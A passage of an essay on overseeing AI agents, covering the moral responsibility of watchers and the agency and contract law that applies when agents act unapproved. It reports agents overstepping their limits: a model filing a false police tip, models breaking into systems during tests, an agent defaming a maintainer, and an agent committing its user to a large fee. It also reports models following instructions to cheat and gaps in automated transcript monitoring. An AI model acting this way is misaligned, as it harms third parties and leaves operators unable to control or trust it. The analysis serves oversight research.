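Watching is probably a better use of attention than approving each action in software work, which produced most of this evidence. Software accounts for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's data, and programmers keep old versions of their code, so many mistakes can be reversed for days. When an agent writes to strangers, there is much less time to reverse a mistake, so the case for approving each message is stronger. The tester study suggests that such approval works only if there are few enough messages for someone to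 read them properly.

### The tip to the Philadelphia police

An operator can also record everything an agent does and never look at the entry that matters. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

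Anthropic was the operator here as well as the developer. It had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Even an attentive watcher who knew these rules might have let the tip through, because it is not obvious whether a false tip counts as "destructive". But the first failure was that Anthropic did not notice the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay unacceptable.

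The police also had a copy of the tip, but it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. They found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases it covers, including this one, as having minimal real-world impact. That is fair about the outcome, but no one watching the agent brought it about. If the tip had reached a detective, the intervention window would have closed when the detective acted on it, quite possibly weeks before anyone at Anthropic looked.

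Reviewing old records at this scale takes software. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which the company's models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, found three of the break-ins but left out a set of transcripts containing the fourth, from January 2026. The company came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. A person reading one flagged transcript every minute without a break would need about 17 years.

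This larger search found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. Anthropic published that result on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it discovered the tip. An automated search finds only what it is set to look for in the files it is given, so this one may have missed the tip because it didn't include the transcript, or because it treated a form on a police website as too minor to count.

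Someone also has to be responsible for watching. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about the break-ins, US Representative Casar's office asked again whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". Anthropic had not answered the first time.

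## When a watcher is morally responsible

Telling an employee to watch an agent gives them a duty, but it doesn't make them to blame for everything the agent does. The conditions for blame that Porter and colleagues list mostly require that the person had control over the harm and either knew about it or had a fair chance of finding out.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) illustrates the control condition with a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes the knowledge condition for someone overseeing a delivery drone, who must understand why it is crashing and how to prevent the crash.

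### Two conditions at three moments

An operator has the most control when granting standing permission. MJ Rathbun's operator could have kept the agent off the blog, or made it ask before posting about a named person. Whether the operator could have foreseen the harm depends on how specifically one describes the harm. Few people would have predicted the attack on Shambaugh, but anyone could have predicted that an agent told to blog often and answer strangers by itself might publish something rude or false about a real person.

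Almost any harm can count as foreseeable if a critic describes it vaguely enough, but not if a defender adds enough detail. A fair description is probably just specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, "something false about a real person" is specific enough, because it suggests requiring approval for posts that name people.

An operator may notice the harm too late to stop it, or she may have a working stop button but be looking at something else and see no reason to press it. In either case, she can be blamed only for failing in a duty to watch or for an earlier choice that left her unable to help.

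An operator who learns what an agent did only after it acted can control only what happens next. MJ Rathbun's operator could have corrected the post, apologised or stopped the agent. The operator also now knew how the agent used its freedom to publish, so leaving that freedom in place was a new decision. If the agent had attacked a second maintainer that week, the operator could not have claimed to be surprised.

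### Blame for doing nothing

Most of what a watcher can do wrong is an omission, and being able to prevent a harm isn't enough to make someone responsible for it. GitHub's staff, for example, could also have removed the attack on Shambaugh. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, in which blame for an unintended harm depends on both an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so.

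An operator's obligation comes mainly from having created the risk. Someone who lights a bonfire has a duty to watch it that a passer-by does not have. When an employee watches an agent that someone else set up, the obligation comes from the job instead, and it seems to extend no further than the time and controls the employer provides.

For a watcher to be morally responsible for not doing something, it must also have been the right thing to do. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record, so it is hard to blame the operator for not deleting the attack after that request, although leaving it up without a correction is less defensible.

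A watcher who couldn't have acted at the time may still be to blame because of an earlier choice. Philosophers often discuss a drunk driver who is too impaired to brake. He is still to blame for the crash, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace the blame back to the choice that left him unable to act. In the same way, any blame for publishing the food writer's false review goes back to the settings that let her agent publish while she slept.

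Blame can also be traced to someone other than the watcher. If a manager gives one employee fifty agents to watch, and the employee misses a harmful action because there are too many to follow, the manager is to blame.

Philosophers disagree about how much an outcome should affect blame, a question known as the problem of moral luck. Suppose two bloggers choose the same careless settings, and only one of their agents publishes a falsehood. The bloggers are equally blameworthy if people deserve blame only for their choices, but the one whose agent published the falsehood is more blameworthy if blame extends to results. The answer affects how harshly to judge an operator after a harm, though both bloggers had the same reason to choose better settings.

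### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that autonomous machines can cause harms for which nobody is to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the manufacturer or operator of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict what it will do, and so cannot be morally responsible for what it does. In his view, society would have to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

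As Kneer and Christen recount, Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He thought blaming its programmer or commanding officer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He also thought no one could hold the aircraft responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and a machine cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that such weapons should be prohibited. Adding a human watcher would address his objection only if the watcher could recognise the crime and stop it in time.

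The usual reply is that someone chose to use the machine. An operator who knows that she cannot predict an agent can respond by giving it fewer permissions. Kneer and Christen also mention the philosopher Sven Nyholm's proposal that people can be responsible for machines they supervise, much as supervisors are sometimes responsible for the people under them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

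This reply works well for MJ Rathbun's operator, who gave an unpredictable agent a public blog and told it not to ask. It doesn't apply to an operator who took every sensible precaution but whose agent caused harm that nobody could have foreseen. Most people would call that an accident, as they would for the driver who lost a wheel. If millions of careful operators run agents, such accidents could become common, and many victims would have nobody to blame.

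Another reply is that better design can prevent gaps from opening. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) adapt to agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant people's reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different.
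- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it. (This is a requirement on how people build and run a system, while tracing in the drunk driver's case is a way of assigning blame afterwards.)

A system can track some reasons and miss others. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to reasons to brake or change lanes but not to its passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. MJ Rathbun seems to have failed in a similar way. Its personality file included an instruction not to be an asshole, but it attacked Shambaugh anyway. The operator probably failed to meet the tracing condition too, because they apparently did not understand what the agent might do with a blog.

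### Owing an answer without deserving blame

The duty to explain oneself, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separate from blame, is central to Baum and colleagues' account of oversight. Baum and colleagues describe a research group leader whose agent handles dozens of professional messages an hour. Over a week, the agent declines many meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that was already taken. But because students tend to ask at short notice, the agent disproportionately turns down students who want supervision. The leader would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she could read every refusal as it went out and find nothing wrong.

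Baum and colleagues therefore want much of the oversight to happen before and after the agent acts. In advance, the leader writes a "normative agenda" that sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter (such as mentoring students and keeping unpublished work confidential), and when it must hand a decision back to her. During the work, she steps in when the agent hands a decision back. Afterwards, she looks for patterns in the record and revises the agenda.

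On this account, she meets the duty that comes with her role by writing and maintaining the agenda. If harm follows, her responsibility depends mainly on whether the agenda suited that role and whether she reviewed the record as carefully as the risks required. It doesn't matter much whether she foresaw the particular email.

Even if the leader did all this well, she still owes an answer to the people whose interests the agenda should have protected, such as a neglected student. Baum and colleagues call this "strict moral answerability", an idea Kiener developed in earlier work. She can justify what happened by showing that it was not wrong, or excuse it by showing that it was wrong but blaming her would be unfair. She becomes open to blame only if she can do neither.

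The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only for harms they had an opportunity to consider in the situation itself. Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough, because taking precautions against a type of harm is a way of responding to the reasons against it. This view resembles tracing but does not require an earlier fault.

The operator is open to ordinary blame if they wrote a careless agenda or neglected to review the record. If the agent fails to follow a good agenda, its provider is answerable. The operator and the provider may each be fully answerable for the same harm, because one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. Baum and colleagues leave aside cases where several people share oversight or where the operator is an institution, so their account does not cover many businesses.

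By this standard, MJ Rathbun's operator owes an answer and also deserves blame. The agent's instructions contained a purpose and one broad prohibition, but the operator also told it "you respond, dont ask me", which discouraged it from referring decisions back. The operator's answer was anonymous and came six days late.

Answerability fills only part of the gap, though. Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with blame, and a person whom an agent has defamed may want more than an explanation. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question. They also concede that operators could write agendas and hold reviews just for show. They think current agents probably don't meet their proposal's technical requirements, in which case people should postpone high-risk uses. But answerability suits watch-only oversight well, because an injured person can demand an answer without first proving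 that the operator was looking at the screen.

### The moral crumple zone

A watcher may also get blame that belongs to others. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A watcher who takes the blame instead protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, so the staff relied on an indirect reading, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. The staff made mistakes, but the room's designers gave them misleading information, and managers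 ignored filters that kept clogging. Elish sees the same danger for the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. A court later convicted the driver.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people assign blame when a main driver and a standby driver share control of a car. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian, then rated blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. In the version closest to watch-only oversight, the machine drove towards the pedestrian and the human on standby failed to swerve.

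In the first study, with 786 participants, the car and its maker averaged 68 when a machine filled both roles but 57 when a human was on standby, although the machine made the same mistake each time. In the second study, the car and its maker averaged 76 when the car was fully automated and 60 when a human was on standby. In each study, when both drivers erred, participants rated humans about 17 points higher than machines. This gap varied a lot in later studies and was under 3 points in the largest, which had 2,000 participants.

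These results support Elish's suspicion that putting a human beside a machine can protect the machine's maker from blame. They don't show that it was unfair to blame the humans in these stories, because those humans could have swerved.

People seem to judge users of AI agents differently. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 50 people in each group read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after dealing with a user. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) gave each of 300 adults one of three stories about a flawed legal recommendation made with AI.

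| Study and scale | What the human did | Human's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and Lagnado, blame, 0–100 | Told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| | Told the AI to make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| | Set neither the goal nor the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| Liu and Li, responsibility, 1–7 | Judged the evidence, using AI to search | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| | Could revise or reject the AI's recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
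| | Mostly checked procedure, then confirmed | 3.87 | 4.76 |

In both studies, the human's score fell as the AI made more of the decisions, but it stayed well above the bottom of the scale. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave nearly 50 points to a user who had not set the goal. When the story included the AI's developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but their view of the AI's role did not weaken. Liu and Li changed the AI's role, the human's authority and the chances to intervene all at once, so their results can't show which of these mattered.

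People blamed the human more than the machine in the car studies, but less than the machine when an agent chose to hack. One plausible reason is that the standby driver's job was to catch mistakes and he or she missed a clear chance, while the user had only given an instruction. If so, operators who promise to watch may attract more blame than those who promise nothing. But the studies also differ in the kind of harm and the kind of machine.

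If an AI cannot bear blame, the blame people give it has to go to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the blame. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of its share moved to the user or the victim. This problem may be worse when an agent seems to have a mind. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people who see a mind in an AI are more likely to blame it. MJ Rathbun had a name, a blog and an apparent temper, which may have led people to see a mind in it.

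### Keeping one's hands clean

The opposite worry is that operators may prefer not to know what their agents do. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid 597 people according to the die rolls they reported, so lying could earn them more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report for them, and only about 15% were honest when they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment gave similar results.

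People were apparently more willing to cheat when they could turn a dial and didn't have to spell out how. But when they gave a machine written instructions, as most operators do, only about a quarter asked it to be dishonest, about the same share as with human helpers. An operator who names only a result, such as more sales, may be more like the person turning the dial.

Language models were also more likely than human helpers to follow instructions to cheat fully. The models followed about 60% of these instructions in a tax task and 95% in the die task, while the human helpers followed about 25% to 40%. The models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

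Having no real choice also makes people feel less responsible. Faas and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated drone through ten emergencies, with one, two, four or six actions available. Those with only one action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, so a watcher who has a real choice may not need many controls to take the job seriously.

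Whether a watcher with no real choice deserves sympathy depends on who took the choice away. An employee whose company provides an unreadable log and no stop button is at risk of becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little control over. An operator who turns off notifications to avoid seeing what the agent does caused their own ignorance, and is to blame for the harms that checking the notifications would have prevented.

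## When the law treats an unapproved action as the operator's own

A contract can bind an operator who never saw it and did nothing wrong. One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny startup in San Francisco, asked his agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a syndicated *New York Times* report, describes how the agent found people connected with the event while he slept, sent them messages and negotiated at length with a Swiss businessman. By morning the agent had agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, and they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

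The report mentions no lawsuit, so whether he owed the 24,000 francs is still open. Most lawyers would start with agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main American rules. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow its Restatements but don't have to.

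### Is the agent a tool or a kind of employee?

Under the Restatement, a principal and a legal agent must both be persons and must agree to the arrangement. An AI agent is not a person in law, so it cannot be a legal agent. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares a program that makes deals to a typewriter or a fax machine. She says that if it malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other machine. In IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a working group of Singapore lawyers starts from the similar position that people and companies answer for what they do through AI.

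DeMott wrote in 2006 about programs that worked within fixed constraints. Some scholars have since proposed that courts treat more capable software as a legal agent. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses agency law to identify problems, such as whether an open-ended instruction has unstated limits and how often an agent should ask for consent. A court could likewise apply agency law by analogy without deciding that software is a person.

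An operator like Heyneman can be worse off if the law treats his AI agent as a mere tool than if it treats it like an employee. A legal agent who exceeds his authority usually doesn't bind the principal. But if the AI agent is only a tool, nobody exceeded any authority, and its message to the businessman is Heyneman's message. He would have to argue that no reasonable person would have taken it as a firm commitment, or that he made a mistake the law should undo.

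### What the operator authorised

A legal agent has actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants him to act as he does. This authority is express if the principal put it into words and implied if it follows from the circumstances. It also covers steps necessary or incidental to the job. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, gives the example of a mechanic told to repair some brakes. He needs no separate permission to turn a socket anticlockwise, but the instruction surely doesn't authorise him to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

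Incidental steps can include accepting a seller's terms. In *Dye v. Tamko*, which the American Law Institute summarises, a federal appeals court held homeowners to contract terms printed on the wrapping of shingle packages that their hired roofers had opened. By the same reasoning, an operator who sends an AI agent to buy something has probably agreed to the ordinary terms the agent clicks through.

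Heyneman's request plainly covered writing to strangers and arranging coffee, but probably not the sponsorship. Yao (2026) discusses the case in *Acting with AI* and concludes that a general request for access shouldn't authorise a five-figure commitment. The organisers could reply that some events sell stage time to sponsors, so paying was an ordinary way to get it. Even so, a human assistant would have asked before spending $31,000 of a tiny startup's money. The instructions could settle the point, but the news report gives no detail beyond the fact that the agent went against them. If they banned spending, the agent had no actual authority to agree to any fee.

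Yao adds that a user who knowingly grants blanket authority to pay may bear part of the fault. That would help a court divide the damages for a wrong, but it wouldn't help with a claim for the sponsorship fee, because the contract either binds Heyneman or doesn't.

The Restatement's test depends on what the legal agent reasonably believed, but it is doubtful that software believes anything. A court could instead ask what a competent human assistant would have understood from the same instructions, settings and history.

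Watching matters because it becomes part of that history. The New York State Bar Association (2020) notes that a principal's acquiescence in a legal agent's acts can show implied authority. Suppose Heyneman's agent had booked three smaller events for about 500 francs each, and he had seen every charge without objecting. A fourth booking at 600 francs would look authorised, but one at 24,000 would not, because tolerating small charges doesn't suggest that he would accept one more than forty times as large.

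An operator who never looked at the charges has acquiesced less clearly, since people can hardly accept what they don't know about. An attentive operator who lets small oversteps pass may therefore be bound by more of the agent's actions than an inattentive one. She can prevent this by objecting to the first overstep and changing the settings. An agent that starts each session with no memory of the last one can't learn from the operator's silence as a human employee would, so a court that applied the belief test strictly might ignore earlier sessions.

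### What the other side could reasonably believe

Someone who deals with an agent usually can't see its instructions. The doctrine of apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes that a legal agent has authority, if that belief comes from something the principal said or did. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, apparent authority can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed legal agent. An AI agent's assurance to a seller that it has permission to spend is therefore not enough, on its own, to establish apparent authority.

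DeMott describes two cases that show how much a principal has to do to be bound. In the first, from 2006, the company Recovery Express had given an email address to a man who held no position there. He used it to buy old railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The court reasoned that if an email address were enough, even a night watchman could bind a company to the same contracts as its president could.

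In the second case, from 1917, a company that made musical recordings hired singers for recitals to show how accurate the recordings were. It had privately told its legal agent to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue. He promised ordinary fees instead, as was normal in the music business, and the court held the company to that promise.

By analogy, an operator who presents an agent to suppliers as the firm's purchasing desk probably creates apparent authority, and a spending limit hidden in the agent's settings wouldn't help the operator. Just giving the agent a mailbox is probably not enough. It is unclear from the news report whether the Swiss businessman knew he was dealing with software. If the messages seemed to come from Heyneman himself, apparent authority doesn't fit well, because the businessman thought he was dealing with Heyneman directly, not with someone acting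 for him.

Silence can also create apparent authority. In *Panamerican Operating, Inc., a Texas Corporation v. Maud Smith Estate*, a Texas court quoted the Restatement's comment that silence counts when a reasonable person would speak up to correct what others will infer from it. People infer nothing from the silence of someone they don't know is there, so an operator's silence might create apparent authority if their name is on the email thread, but not if they follow the negotiation from a private dashboard.

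Estoppel closes much of this gap, since the third party doesn't have to know that anyone is watching. Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, a person can be liable to a third party who changed position to their detriment because they believed a deal was on that person's account. The person must either have caused the belief, intentionally or carelessly, or have had notice of it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. Section 2.06 has a similar rule for principals the third party didn't know existed.

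The notice rule closely fits an operator who says nothing when she sees organisers turn away another sponsor because of her agent's promise. If she is asleep, the rule doesn't fit, but the organisers could argue that she was careless to leave an agent free to make promises all night.

### Does an unread notification count?

An operator can also adopt an AI agent's act after it happens. The American Law Institute defines ratification as affirming someone else's earlier act, which then takes effect as if a legal agent with actual authority had done it. In *Bronson's Executor v. Chappell*, the US Supreme Court held in 1871 that a person who lets another act for him without objection, or later adopts the acts by his conduct, is bound as if he had given formal authority.

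Page writes in *What Amounts To Ratification*, part of an old treatise on contracts, that a person ratifies an unauthorised contract by keeping its benefits with full knowledge, or by merely acquiescing if the other side then relies on that acquiescence. Ratification also has to cover the whole transaction, so Heyneman couldn't have kept a sponsor's speaking slot while rejecting the sponsor's fee.

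All of this requires knowledge of the relevant facts. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, another model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows all of them. Under that wording, silence alone would rarely be enough. The Restatement also accepts conduct from which others can reasonably infer consent, but it too protects people who didn't know the material facts.

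An unread notification probably doesn't ratify anything, because an operator who hasn't opened it doesn't know the price and hasn't decided whether to accept it. Stern and Greenwood (2025) suggest in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that a customer who could correct an agent's error but chooses not to has arguably adopted the transaction. That is convincing for someone who read the order and left it alone, but someone who never opened the review screen made no choice, despite having the opportunity.

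The protection is weaker for an operator who knows she lacks the facts, because section 4.06 of the Restatement covers only people who were unaware that they lacked them. Suppose Heyneman's phone had shown the line "Davos: agreement reached", and he had accepted the slot without opening the message to see the terms. A court could find that he took the risk, because a reasonable person would have looked. The outcome might depend on the wording of the notification's preview.

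Estoppel also has a lower threshold than ratification because it requires only notice, which in the Restatement includes facts a person has reason to know. Many unread alerts marked "payment agreed" might meet that requirement even if the operator ratified nothing.

Some operators might try to address this in advance by announcing that they accept whatever their agents do. That announcement is too vague to ratify a particular past act, because ratification has to identify what it approves. However, it grants very broad authority for future acts.

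In California, where Heyneman lives, *Section 2314* of the Civil Code lets a person rescind a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts. If he had replied "great, thanks" to news of the slot before he learned of the fee, he could probably have withdrawn that approval. But Swiss law might govern the deal instead, since the businessman and the event were in Switzerland.

The UNIDROIT (2016) model rules for international commercial contracts let the other side set a reasonable deadline for ratification, after which the principal can no longer ratify. If the organisers had written "confirm by Friday" and Heyneman had not replied, he would have had no contract under those rules, though his silence might count as consent under others.

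The Restatement allows ratification only if the actor was a legal agent or purported to be one. The American Law Institute describes an appeals court applying that limit to an advertiser's unlawful text messages. Read literally, the limit rules out ratifying anything software does. A court would probably still hold the operator to the deal by finding that she accepted it herself when she knowingly kept the benefits.

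### Contracts that no human reviewed

An operator can't escape a contract merely by showing that no human looked at it. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two parties' software can form a contract even if no human was aware of what it did or reviewed the resulting terms. The Act calls such software an "electronic agent", but DeMott points out that the Act's official commentary treats it as a tool of the person using it.

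Section 14 removes one objection, but the rest of contract law still applies. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* warns retailers not to assume that every purchase by an agent will be enforceable against the consumer, and notes that proving the agent's authority afterwards can be difficult.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which a United Nations commission adopted in 2024, deals more directly with unexpected actions. It also recognises contracts that no human reviewed, and it attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Heyneman could probably show that the sponsorship surprised him. Whether the businessman should have realised this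 depends on what he knew about the startup and about who was writing the messages. The Model Law has legal force only where a legislature has enacted it.

Courts have had to decide what it means to know something when only machines were trading. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with automated software. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of outside prices, and the list of open orders nearly emptied. A B2C2 director had written a fallback price into its program for such moments. It was 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's platform then automatically bought ether at around that price for traders whose borrowed positions it was closing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

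Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had made a mistake so obvious that it invalidated the contracts. Four of the five judges rejected this. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it did exactly what its programmer had written, so the judges looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until each trade. They found that he had set the price to protect B2C2, not to exploit someone else's error. They also thought the traders were mistaken about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the contracts.

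Jonathan Mance dissented. In his view, the test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he concluded that any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach gives a watching operator a reason to be careful, because it takes into account what a human learns before the contract forms. Suppose an airline's website offers a $900 ticket for $9, and an agent starts to book it. An operator who sees the error and lets the booking continue may lose the ticket, while one who is asleep may keep it. Under Mance's approach, the sleeping operator would probably lose it too.

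But the majority's test is hard to apply to agents that run on language models. B2C2's director had chosen the figure of 10 himself, whereas nobody had chosen 24,000 francs before Heyneman's agent agreed to it.

A company may also have to pay for what its software says when the dispute isn't about a contract the software concluded. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after booking. Vonk (2026), in *When your agent promises something that is not true*, recounts the airline's argument that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and had to answer for itself. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled for the passenger, finding that he did not have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

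The decision against the airline is narrower than Vonk's conclusion that anything an agent says counts as the operator's own statement. It came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose decisions don't bind other courts. The tribunal also relied on the airline's failure to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, so a more careful company might have won.

### The same deal with Heyneman awake, or silent for a week

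Heyneman objected as soon as he understood what had happened. Suppose he had instead watched the negotiation and said nothing, or read the agreement in the morning and stayed silent for a week.

| | Asleep, then objects | Awake and watching, says nothing | Reads it in the morning, silent for a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | Probably none for the sponsorship | Possible, if the agent announced the payment before agreeing to it | Probably none, since later silence can't change what he had authorised that night |
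| Apparent authority | Only if he had presented the agent as able to make such deals | The same, unless the businessman knew he was following | The same as if he objects |
| Estoppel | Weak, since it rests on careless set-up | Strong, if the organisers relied on the deal to their cost | Strong for losses during the week |
| Ratification | None | None from watching alone | Possible, and likely if he also used a sponsor's benefits |
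| Agent as his tool | Depends on how the message looked and on the law of mistake | Very hard to claim a mistake | Harder with each day he waits |

The middle column assumes that he had time to act. If the agent proposed the fee and accepted it within five seconds, he could have watched the deal happen without having a chance to prevent it. Estoppel requires only reasonable steps, so he would probably be protected if he immediately told the organisers that the software had no authority to agree, which might also keep them from printing his logo.

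If he never read the message, his week of silence would do little more to ratify the deal than if he had been asleep. The organisers might still have a claim if he had seen enough to have reason to know about the deal.

The bottom row depends on the law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood set out the American rule for a mistake by one party. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and have a material effect that harms the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The requirement about risk is the difficult one for Heyneman, because he gave an unpredictable tool the power to negotiate overnight, and a court might think that people who do this accept its errors. Stern and Greenwood ask whether that would be a good rule but do not answer.

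### A right to reverse what nobody has reviewed yet

An operator can avoid most of these arguments by making the agent ask before it commits to anything. Andrew Lee, whose company built the tool that Heyneman used, told the *New York Times* that a bot might draft any number of emails but shouldn't send one unchecked. Such pre-approval would have ruled out a negotiation that finished overnight. An operator who reviews an agent's purchases only once a week needs a way to undo them.

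Stern and Greenwood read section 10 of UETA as letting customers reverse a transaction if the shopping agent offered no means to prevent or correct an error, whatever the provider's terms of use say about who bears the loss. The section's wording is narrower. It protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with *another person's* software, reports it promptly and hasn't used what arrived. That could describe someone who types 100 instead of 1 when ordering mugs from an automated shop, but it may not describe someone whose own agent orders 100 mugs, because the human made no error. Stern and Greenwood's reading is strongest when a provider runs the agent, since the customer is then arguably dealing with the provider's software.

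A contract with the seller gives firmer protection. A buyer who reviews orders every Monday could ask for a clause like this one:

> Within ten days of confirmation, the buyer may cancel any order its automated purchasing system places, if the goods are unused. Silence or acceptance of delivery during that time is not approval.

The first sentence gives the human time to review an order, and the second blocks the argument that the buyer ratified the order by leaving it alone. The cancellation period must be longer than the gap between reviews. If orders arrive evenly through the week and the human reviews them weekly, a 24-hour right to cancel still covers only about one order in seven at each review. A seven-day period covers them all only if the reviewer acts immediately, while a ten-day period leaves three days to investigate. Fourteen days allows for one missed review, but then the reviewer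 must act immediately at the next one.

Sellers have good reason to resist the clause. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns that consumers may cite an agent's involvement to reverse purchases they merely regret. A seller might accept the clause only for orders that break written limits, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted goods, or might charge for restocking. Applying written limits requires proof of what they were at the time of the order. Payment networks have begun to ask for similar evidence. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), Visa requires providers of agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match the scope of the delegation and keep records.

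Limits on purchase size could also prevent many of the worst orders. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* recommends them alongside confirmation prompts and alerts. A cap of 1,000 francs, enforced by the payment system, would have stopped Heyneman's agent from paying for the sponsorship, but not from promising to pay, as it did.

The clause binds only sellers who have agreed to it, and the organisers of an event that opens in a few days are unlikely to agree to a ten-day right to cancel. IMDA's working group notes that people with little bargaining power may accept most of the risk. A marketplace could include the clause in its terms for all sellers. Consumers in the European Union already have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but businesses don't, and the right excludes many bookings for a fixed date.

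The buyer also has to make sure the clause is part of the contract. Quoine had published a notice on its website reserving the right to cancel trades at abnormal prices. The courts held that the notice was not part of Quoine's agreement with traders, under which completed orders were irreversible.

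## Liability for harm: the agent's wrongs and the operator's own negligence

Shambaugh had no contract with the person who ran MJ Rathbun, so he would have to seek compensation under tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence and defamation. He could argue that the operator is liable for the agent's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's, or that the operator was negligent.

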